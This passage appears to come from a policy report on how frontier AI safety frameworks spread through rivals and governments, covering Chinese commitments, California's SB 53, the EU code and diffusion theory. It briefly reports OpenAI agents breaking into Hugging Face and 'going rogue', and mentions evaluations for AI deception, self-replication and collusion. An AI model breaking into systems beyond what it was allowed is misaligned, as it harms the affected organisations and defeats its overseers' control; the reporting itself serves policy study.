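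The tests have different purposes, however. Companies at Seoul promised to look for severe risks, while the Chinese signatories promise to test large models mainly for general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and for performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The 2024 text never mentions weapons. Its closest reference to a loss of human control is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

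The Chinese commitments also handle vulnerabilities differently. Their clause covers the software and hardware that a model runs on, and the company itself looks for vulnerabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says the signatories made broader promises, including continuous testing and alignment checks, but neither phrase appears in the alliance's published English text.

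The "baselines" in clause I are the closest thing to a threshold. The Chinese term is 安全风险基线, and the full phrase, in a clause the 2025 revision left unchanged, means baselines "that fit actual needs". In security work, a baseline is usually a minimum standard that a system must meet, not a level of danger that triggers action. A company could treat its baseline as a threshold, but it has not promised to do so or to publish the baseline.

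Suppose a signatory finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Under the Seoul commitments, if it had set that capability as its limit, it could not release the model without adequate safeguards. The Chinese commitments call for it to have a team and a procedure for dealing with the risk and to warn the public in the model's documentation, but it could then release the model.

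The Chinese text is more demanding in other areas. Singer notes that it has fuller requirements for data and infrastructure, and a specific line on open-source releases, which matter a great deal for developers such as DeepSeek. He suggests that the text omits red lines because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

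### Who runs the alliance

The alliance is an industry body, but the state is closely involved in running it. Its secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to a CAICT notice republished by Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site.

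CAICT has several other kinds of influence over developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes it as central to national AI standards, safety testing and company commitments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026. Wei Kai, a CAICT expert, is also vice-chair of a standards group whose leaders come from several state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. So the organisation that sends a company a request may later test that company's models or help write the standards for them.

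It is less clear what a company risks by refusing to sign. The commitments contain no penalty, and a company that offers a public chatbot must file its model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, whether or not it has signed. Any consequences are probably indirect. Singer points out that recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020, along with an industry pledge, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that stays out might therefore have less say over future rules and look uncooperative to the ministry.

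Moonshot AI and Xiaomi have not signed the commitments, and neither is known to have suffered for it. No public list exists of the companies CAICT asked to sign, so we can't tell whether any refused.

Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had also approached Chinese companies before May 2024, though he doesn't name the companies. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. Seven months later, most of China's leading developers signed the domestic commitments. A request from a body close to their own government probably influenced them more than one from the British or South Korean government, but the domestic commitments were also much easier to keep.

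### The follow-up and the 2025 revision

After the launch, CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when it encouraged companies to share their methods for assessing risk. This is the best evidence that Western frameworks reached Chinese developers through an official channel.

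CAICT and its partners released a revised version on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Despite its title, "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework", it is still a list of shared promises and not a framework in the sense used here. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the first five clauses unchanged.

Clause VI now commits companies to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. It defines neither term and no longer mentions agents, robots, bias or discrimination. Yu warned at the same session that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so the clause may be meant to cover weapons. If so, companies have promised to study the danger but have not said what they would do if they found it. In a new clause VII, companies promise international cooperation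 and public education.

The number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of general-purpose models, so the revised commitments cover little more of frontier AI development than before.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek took part in the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as "conspicuously absent", while Concordia AI reports that the official website added five companies to the original seventeen, which included DeepSeek. The confusion may arise because the revised text presents the revision as an initiative by members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose founders were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. The original companies may have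 stayed on the list without signing anything new.

The association was announced at the Paris summit as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its founding document supports early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, but the commitments released under its name five months later contain none. The association had no budget or staff of its own in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions.

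Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether companies kept their commitments. The official website lists 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI found these fairly generic and learned little from them about any individual company. After the July launch, CAICT promised to work with signatories on disclosure and testing. Six months later, CAICT wrote in its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), that the industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action. CAICT evidently did not think the commitments had met that need.

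The disclosures don't separate one company from another, so nobody can calculate a completion rate like the 54% for the Seoul signatories. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from September and October 2026 mention two steps by individual companies, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance, but either could have happened without the commitments.

### The Shanghai laboratory's framework

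The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the same conference. The framework sets yellow and red lines, a kind of threshold that the companies' commitments lack.

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed these lines a year earlier, at the 2024 conference, as part of his "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in proportion to capabilities. That conference took place after the Seoul summit, so his proposal isn't evidence that the lines developed independently of Western frameworks.

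Under the framework, a developer checks for danger at three points:

1. Before training, it predicts what the model will be able to do from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.
2. Before release, it tests the model against the yellow and red lines.
3. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and reassesses the risk.

The framework covers more dangers than most company frameworks. Besides cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, it sets thresholds for manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

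The two organisations also applied it by testing 18 leading Chinese and foreign models for signs that any had crossed a line. They used software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the work showed Chinese evaluations becoming more like American and British ones in the risks they studied and the methods they used. This is unusually direct evidence of borrowing, because the laboratory used the same tools as well as similar wording.

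Concordia AI has continued testing through its own monitoring platform and released version 2.0 in July 2026. The next month it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold and that its risk indices had risen severalfold. But Concordia AI is an outside group, and developers have not promised to respond if their models cross the threshold. Neither Concordia AI nor the laboratory can make them respond.

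### What the government has said about frontier risk

Official guidance in China now covers catastrophic risks more explicitly than the companies' commitments do. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, published with the country's computer emergency team in September 2024. It gives advice to the whole sector and discusses weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models.

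TC260 has updated the document every September since. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control as a governing principle and introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A capability threshold depends only on what the model can do, so a dangerous model with few users could cross a threshold and still receive a moderate risk level from TC260.

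The guidance is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Cyberspace Administration guided the project, and that it could offer a preview of future standards and perhaps regulations. So far the rules have lagged behind it:

- The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI among the dangers to monitor, alongside epidemics and cybersecurity.
- TC260's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they mention frontier risks only briefly.
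- The Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI in October 2025, but no new legal duties.

In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the combination of AI and biology, and that TC260 had released version 3.0. TC260's priorities for 2026 also include standards for agents and safety guardrails. None of these steps yet requires a developer to publish a framework.

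### Convergence or a separate channel

Singer sees the commitments as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were converging. He argues that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort, because a policy needs Chinese roots to be seen as legitimate. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Bletchley. On this view, the December commitments prepared Chinese companies to join the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks.

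The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, calls this an "imagined convergence". It argues that the two sides use the same words for different things, since "AI safety" in Chinese policy includes the political security of the Communist Party. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the national standard with 31 risk categories. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Threats to "core socialist values" come first among the risks the questions must cover.

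The China Media Project illustrated the effect by asking three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models gave stock answers about the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's recommended some programmes but also promoted the government's. This test used only one question, and it is better evidence about the standard than about the commitments. Still, a company could satisfy most of the red-teaming clause with political tests it already had to run, so the clause may have changed very little.

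The political reading can't explain everything, though. CAICT had no need to cite Anthropic's policy if it only wanted companies to check for forbidden opinions, and it also tested whether amateurs could get complete attack code from Chinese coding models. Chinese regulators seem to want both political control and protection from catastrophic misuse, and the commitments are vague enough to serve either aim.

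Companies' later actions count against Singer's more hopeful prediction. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, but the other fourteen companies on the December list that had not signed at Seoul stayed out. None of the twelve companies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* was Chinese. The July revision could also have added thresholds, and CAICT had known about the Western versions for months.

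The July text appears to have been written partly for foreign readers. In the Chinese version, keeping such promises is a key to winning the trust of society, while in the English version it is a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". Reassuring foreign readers is a good reason to use their vocabulary, whatever the drafters intend to do in China.

Experts have gone further than companies. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and advises developers to keep the option of shutting a system down or returning it to an earlier version. Its contributors came from CAICT and from about half of the 22 signatories or their corporate groups. However, the report treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing than catastrophic risks, whose triggers it describes as poorly understood.

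The report also calls for shared ways to check whether developers keep their safety commitments and to compare them over time. Verification is weak in many countries besides China. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the report assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

The commitments seem to have spread through a separate domestic channel, though much of their content came from abroad. Chinese specialists and state bodies have borrowed the idea of thresholds, but the companies have promised only the parts that don't restrict what they release. This is closer to government brokering than to copying between rivals, since a state think tank convened the signatories, supplied the text and set a date for reports, though it never asked them to publish a framework. A company that has signed can tell the government it has made a safety commitment, which may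 give it less reason to make the stricter commitment of publishing a framework.

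## Leading developers asking for laws that require frameworks

In China, a state think tank supplied a text and companies signed it. In California, developers also influenced the law. They had already worked out what a framework was when the legislature, with Anthropic's support, made frameworks a legal requirement. OpenAI opposed the first California bill, but by September 2026 it wanted mandatory rules for the whole United States.

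### Anthropic and SB 1047

At Bletchley in 2023, Amodei described policies like Anthropic's as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He hoped governments would use them to design "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight".

California's Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, was an early attempt to require frameworks by law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a framework. It would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue a company whose protocol fell short of the required standards, even if nobody had been harmed.

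Anthropic (2024) refused to support this version in a letter of 23 July. It did not object to requiring protocols. It compared them to its own policy, to those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, and to the documents that sixteen companies had promised at Seoul two months earlier. Because leading companies already had similar frameworks, it thought a law that only required them would not be an undue burden. But it didn't want officials to decide what went into them. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on their own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product, so the company saw a substantial risk that the state would choose the wrong rules.

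Anthropic proposed a different arrangement:

- Any company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to publish a protocol, but could choose its contents.
- Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that published nothing or lied about their protocols.
- After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if a poor protocol had materially contributed to it.

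Anthropic called the last point the core of its proposal. It argued that a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse. It said developers should therefore have a duty to investigate how people might misuse their models and to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Wiener amended the bill in August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic (2024) still worried that mandatory audits might stray from the main safety questions and that the attorney general could seek court orders too freely.

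Amodei's first argument for the bill was that some companies still had no framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a developer from misdescribing its tests. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy it unprompted, but less than a year after publishing the first framework, it no longer thought its example was enough.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of the same date, arguing that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies with the right expertise, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, as OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the protocols but didn't say what was wrong with requiring them.

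Newsom vetoed the bill in September and asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a better approach.

### How SB 53 became law

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal law based mostly on transparency. As Anthropic later summarised it, the largest developers would have to publish a framework and a report on each new model, and it would be illegal to lie about following the framework or to punish staff who raised concerns. Liability for catastrophes isn't in the summary. Yet a year earlier, Amodei had warned Newsom that under transparency rules alone, a company could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

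Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took a similar approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed further concessions to opponents. Legislators had removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also raised the annual revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million.

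Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the latest amendments. The committee listed no other frontier developer as a supporter. Two business groups opposed the bill outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

OpenAI's position at the time was less clear. In a letter to Newsom on 12 August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to align its rules with national and global standards, and suggested that similar state-by-state rules would have made the Space Race very hard to win. OpenAI now says it supported SB 53. Its support may have come after the committee compiled its list, since the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

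The final law gave Anthropic much of what it had wanted from SB 1047:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Companies must publish a framework but can choose its contents | Lists ten topics and sets no standards for them |
| No new agency to set standards | Sends reports to an existing emergency office |
| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
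| Whistleblower protection for employees but not contractors | The same |
| Shared liability if a poor framework contributes to a catastrophe | Nothing comparable |

This doesn't prove that Anthropic's lobbying produced the law. Business groups wanted lighter rules too, and Anthropic (2025) credited Newsom's experts with the bill's principle of "trust but verify". The law also left out the liability rule that Anthropic had considered most important.

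The legislators attributed the idea of a framework to the developers themselves. According to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), they found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Senator Scott Wiener's office also presented the bill as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

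### Duties, dates and penalties

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. What a company has to do depends on its revenue and on how much computing it has used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic:

- **Below 10^26 operations:** The law imposes no duties.
- **Above 10^26 operations, with revenue of $500 million or less:** The company must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It must not make false statements about catastrophic risk.
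- **Above both limits:** The company must also publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, and it must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fines apply only to companies above both limits, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue limit.

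Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, the deadline that Anthropic had opposed in California. Fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must register from November 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News and Mondaq.

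Illinois followed with SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, groups it with the California and New York laws as part of an emerging common baseline.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Once it does, regulators can demand information, inspect models or order a recall. The Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies may use other means to show that they comply with the law. But a company that signs the safety chapter promises to adopt a framework.

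### What the rules took from the companies

The table compares three passages with what companies had already written. The European column draws on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Subject | A company's framework | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Anthropic, 2023: defined its current level and the next, and promised to define each later one in time | Describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" | Set measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached |
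| Going ahead | Google, 2026: managers review the remaining risk of misuse before external release | Describe how it reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Continue development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Changing the framework | Anthropic, 2023: the board must approve changes | Publish a material change and the reason for it within 30 days | Record how and why the text changed, and give regulators an unredacted copy within five business days |

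California adopted the outline of a framework and left the contents to companies. The Assembly committee explained that a developer need only say "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks. A large developer therefore has to address thresholds, but the law doesn't say how strict they should be. NVIDIA's framework has no capability thresholds, but the company would have to address them if it trained a model above the computing limit, even if the model didn't count as frontier under NVIDIA's own definition.

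The European code also adopted some of the frameworks' contents. It requires a safety margin in case a model improves after testing, similar to Anthropic's original buffer. It suggests scheduling lighter tests by time or training computation, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done since their first frameworks. The code's drafters knew this material well. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had spoken in support of the Seoul commitments, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had helped write the rubric for grading frameworks.

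Both sets of rules added duties that companies had mostly not accepted voluntarily. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and it requires developers to consider the risks of models they use only internally. In Europe, a signatory must forecast when its models will reach the next tier and give independent evaluators free access to its released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. It must also justify its decision to go ahead in a report to the EU AI Office.

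### Documents written to comply

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plan for complying with the law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

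Anthropic kept this document, which is for regulators, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's own view of good practice and can go further than the law or differ from it. OpenAI made the same split between its Frontier Governance Framework, which is for regulators, and its Preparedness Framework.

This separation probably limits what the law can enforce. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has named the compliance document as that framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the state would have a weaker case.

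Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly removed the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave its reasons. SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework in secret, but it would have allowed this change even if the pledge had been in Anthropic's compliance document, because it requires only that developers disclose such changes and explain them.

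The laws had also led few, if any, new companies to adopt frameworks by the end of 2025. All twelve companies on METR's list had published frameworks before SB 53 passed and before the European rules took effect. xAI published the final version of its framework in the month the European rules began to apply, but the timing is the only sign of a connection.

### Who resisted

Meta refused to sign the European code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the underlying law. Meta had published a framework five months earlier to keep its Seoul promise, so it evidently objected to the code's obligations to a regulator rather than to having a framework. Meta still has to comply with the law itself.

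The amendments to SB 53 gave the business groups that opposed it much of what they wanted, and their opposition may have changed the law more than Anthropic's support did. OpenAI opposed the first bill in 2024 for a different reason. It wanted the federal government to regulate, though it said it shared the bill's aim of safe development.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI began to treat state laws as a route to a national one. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal framework that would build on what the state laws had in common. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026).

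On 9 September OpenAI went further, calling for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The proposals included common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on screening orders for synthetic genes. Governor Newsom has signed two of the four, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

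Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also linked the announcement to incidents in which OpenAI's agents went rogue. A company in that position might support regulation because it has learned how serious the risk is, because it wants to repair its reputation, or for both reasons.

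OpenAI wanted a single federal standard in 2024 and still wants one, but its view of state laws has changed. In 2024 it told California to leave frontier models to the federal government, and in 2026 it encouraged states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acts. Amodei had given the same reason for supporting SB 1047 two years earlier, when he told Newsom that Congress probably wouldn't act in time.

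### Whether the rules protect the leaders

Critics of such lobbying suspect that leading companies want rules their competitors can't afford to follow. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A framework costs a similar amount to write whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand, and the leaders have already written theirs. One expert told Fortune that preventing a catastrophe may be only part of OpenAI's reason for wanting more rules in California.

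SB 53's limits are evidence against this explanation. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold doesn't need a framework until its revenue passes $500 million. Even then, it must describe its own approach, which costs much less than meeting a standard set by a rival. Anthropic had also asked for narrow coverage in 2024, when it suggested that SB 1047 should cover a company that modifies someone else's model only if the company spent at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

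These protections may not last. The legislators wrote that smaller companies might need regulation in future, and from 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to change the definitions. A fixed computing threshold also covers more companies as training gets cheaper, though the revenue threshold would still exempt most start-ups from the framework requirement.

The charge is more plausible in Europe. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it doesn't exempt companies with low revenue. This covered all frontier models in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports and ask regulators for help, but they must still adopt a framework. But the European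 Commission expects the code's safety chapter to apply to only a few providers. Independent chairs also led the drafting, so the low threshold is poor evidence of what American developers wanted.

Leading developers must follow these rules too, and they have more models and more internal use to report on. But the law adds little to their costs because they already did much of what it requires. The companies most likely to face extra work are large developers with thin frameworks, such as xAI, rather than small start-ups. Anthropic openly wants a common requirement. It argues that without one, developers would have a growing incentive to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Anthropic gains from such a rule, but the public would too if the disclosures are useful.

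Lehane replies that federal rules should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not entrench incumbents. He also argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier companies currently write most of their own rules. OpenAI's proposed notice rule supports him to some extent, because OpenAI would have been among the first companies required to give notice. Under the rule, a developer would have to inform any organisation whose protected systems its model broke into during testing and materially accessed, altered or damaged.

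There is better evidence for a different complaint, that companies have helped keep the rules on themselves light. Anthropic opposed state-set standards and a dedicated regulator, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 altogether, and SB 53 ended up with neither standards nor audits. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew the best practices, so detailed rules could lock the industry into bad ones. It thought stricter rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, which means from August 2026. OpenAI's September proposals for common tests and independent assessment move towards stricter rules. Anthropic had already asked for more detail about tests, and for regulators who could update the rules, when it endorsed SB 53.

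## How much of the spread can be credited to rivals and how much to governments

How much credit a rival or a government deserves for a company's framework depends on whether and when the company would have published one if no rival had, or if no government had asked for one. A company that would have published anyway owes its framework to neither, even if it had read Anthropic's policy and met the Paris deadline.

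A cause gets credit for a framework here only if the company would have had none by December 2025 without that cause. METR counted twelve frameworks that month. The test uses a fixed date because a deadline can change when a company publishes without changing whether it does. If the Paris deadline only moved a framework from the summer of 2025 to February of that year, governments get credit only for the earlier date. The cut-off also leaves out California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

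Anthropic had no rival's framework to copy, which leaves eleven adoptions to explain.

### How researchers separate the causes

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from organisations that others depend on, such as governments. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another, and normative pressure comes from shared professions and training.

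Political scientists who study how policies spread between governments distinguish more kinds of copying. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tests four mechanisms by which smoking restrictions may have spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Each mechanism has a rough equivalent among AI developers.

| Mechanism | Why a city acts | Equivalent for an AI developer |
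|---|---|---|
| Learning | The rule seems to have worked in other cities | A rival's framework seems to work |
| Economic competition | It fears losing business to nearby cities with different rules | It fears losing staff or customers to a rival |
| Imitation | It wants to look like a larger neighbour | It wants to look like a leading company |
| Coercion | The state passes its own law or overrides local ones | A government applies pressure |

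A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone get burned is learning from what happened, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating him, whatever the consequences. Peer emulation, as used here, covers the first three mechanisms in the table. This is broader than the meaning of "emulation" in this literature. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) defines emulation by how appropriate a policy seems.

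Shipan and Volden estimated each city's chance of adopting a restriction in each year, with a separate measure for each mechanism:

- **Learning:** the share of the state's population that already lived under a similar local rule.
- **Competition:** the population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own. A small town next to an unregulated city five times its size scored 5.
- **Imitation:** whether the nearest larger city had adopted the rule.
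- **Coercion:** whether the state had its own law, and whether that law overrode local ones.

They found evidence for all four. Imitation faded faster than the others, and larger cities learned more from other cities and imitated less.

Eleven companies are far too few for this method. Sixteen developers also signed the Seoul commitments on the same day, so the timing of the governments' request varies little. The study is still useful because it separates motives that look alike from outside and predicts how quickly each should take effect.

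### Which category a voluntary deadline fits

The Paris deadline fits best under coercion, which DiMaggio and Powell define broadly enough to include "both formal and informal pressures" (quoted in Beckert, 2010, *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*). The promise carried no penalty, but AI developers depend on governments for the rules they work under, and the signatories knew that a law might follow.

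Informal pressure can work without an order. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* describes how Powell, in 1979, saw brightly dressed students change into white shirts and navy jackets before interviews with consulting firms because they believed the firms would not take them seriously otherwise.

In Shipan and Volden's main examples of coercion, the American federal government got states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. The British and Korean governments made no comparable threat at Seoul. Their role was closer to that of international institutions, which Shipan and Volden describe as encouraging or pressuring countries to meet common expectations.

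Researchers disagree on whether to count coercion among the ways policies spread. In *Introduction*, an article on how liberal policies spread between countries, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) include it with competition, learning and emulation. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on only the last three. On the shorter list, the Seoul commitments would probably count as emulation, because they made publishing a framework seem like the proper thing to do. The separate term "government brokering" avoids this problem by distinguishing the influence of governments from that of rivals.

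### What the dates can account for

Based on timing alone, government brokering could account for eight to ten of the eleven frameworks. Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA all published after signing the Seoul commitments. Magic published after the Seoul summit but before it signed, so it counts only if the commitments influenced it before it joined them. Google DeepMind counts only if it was preparing for the summit. The eleventh framework is from OpenAI, which first announced its plan in an answer to the UK's 2023 request.

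Copying between rivals could account for all eleven frameworks, because each company published its framework after Anthropic did. Government brokering could account for up to ten of the same frameworks, so the order of events alone can't show how much of the spread to credit to each.

The speed of each response is more informative. Shipan and Volden expect imitation to happen quickly or not at all, because a city that wants to look like a leader soon finds other ways to do so. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it announced its framework 37 days after Anthropic's took effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took almost 17 months, which is slow for imitation. Learning from the early frameworks could explain the delay, but not why six companies published within two weeks of the same summit.

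The pace before the Seoul summit gives a rough estimate of how many frameworks might have appeared without the commitments made there. Two companies followed Anthropic in publishing a framework in the eight months before the summit. At that rate, about five more would have done so by December 2025. Nine did, so governments would get credit for about four. If Google DeepMind was already responding to the coming summit, only one company followed Anthropic without government prompting. In that case, two or three more would have been expected, and governments would get credit for six or seven.

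This calculation assumes a steady rate. The rate might have fallen, since the companies most inclined to copy Anthropic probably did so first. But it might also have risen, because each new framework made the remaining companies look more unusual and because their models were becoming more capable.

### Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not

Seven of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework when they signed had published one by December 2025, compared with none of the ten prominent non-signatories discussed earlier. This difference is weaker evidence for brokering than it first appears, because companies chose whether to sign, and those that did may already have been more likely to publish a framework.

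Suppose that seven of these 23 companies had already decided to write a framework. Signing would have required little extra work from them, so all seven signed, along with six companies that had no such plans. Only those seven then published. This self-selection would produce the same result, seven of thirteen signatories against none of ten non-signatories, even if the commitments had no effect. The non-signatories also differ from the signatories in other ways, since they include several Chinese companies under different rules and three young start-ups.

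The White House commitments of 2023 offer a slightly better comparison because every company in it was willing to make safety promises to a government. Wang and colleagues list sixteen signatories. Three of them had frameworks before Seoul. The other thirteen divide as follows:

| White House signatories without a framework before Seoul | Companies | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
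| Also signed the Seoul commitments | Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA | 5 of 7 |
| Did not sign the Seoul commitments | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 0 of 6 |

So a general willingness to sign safety promises was not enough to produce a framework. But most of the six companies in the second group were not trying to build the most capable general-purpose models, so they had less reason to write one. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the White House promise to protect model weights, which was a poor fit for some signatories because they largely didn't develop models.

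Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA all promised the White House in 2023 that they would protect their weights. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had found nothing public from any of the three that earned a point on this promise. A year later, METR found measures to protect weights in all three companies' frameworks. This fits the view that the Seoul commitments got companies to publish things they had previously kept private or not worked out. However, the White House had not required them to publish anything about weights, and a published policy doesn't prove that the protection exists. IBM and Inflection also scored zero on weights and signed at Seoul, but neither has a framework on METR's list.

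### What similar texts can show

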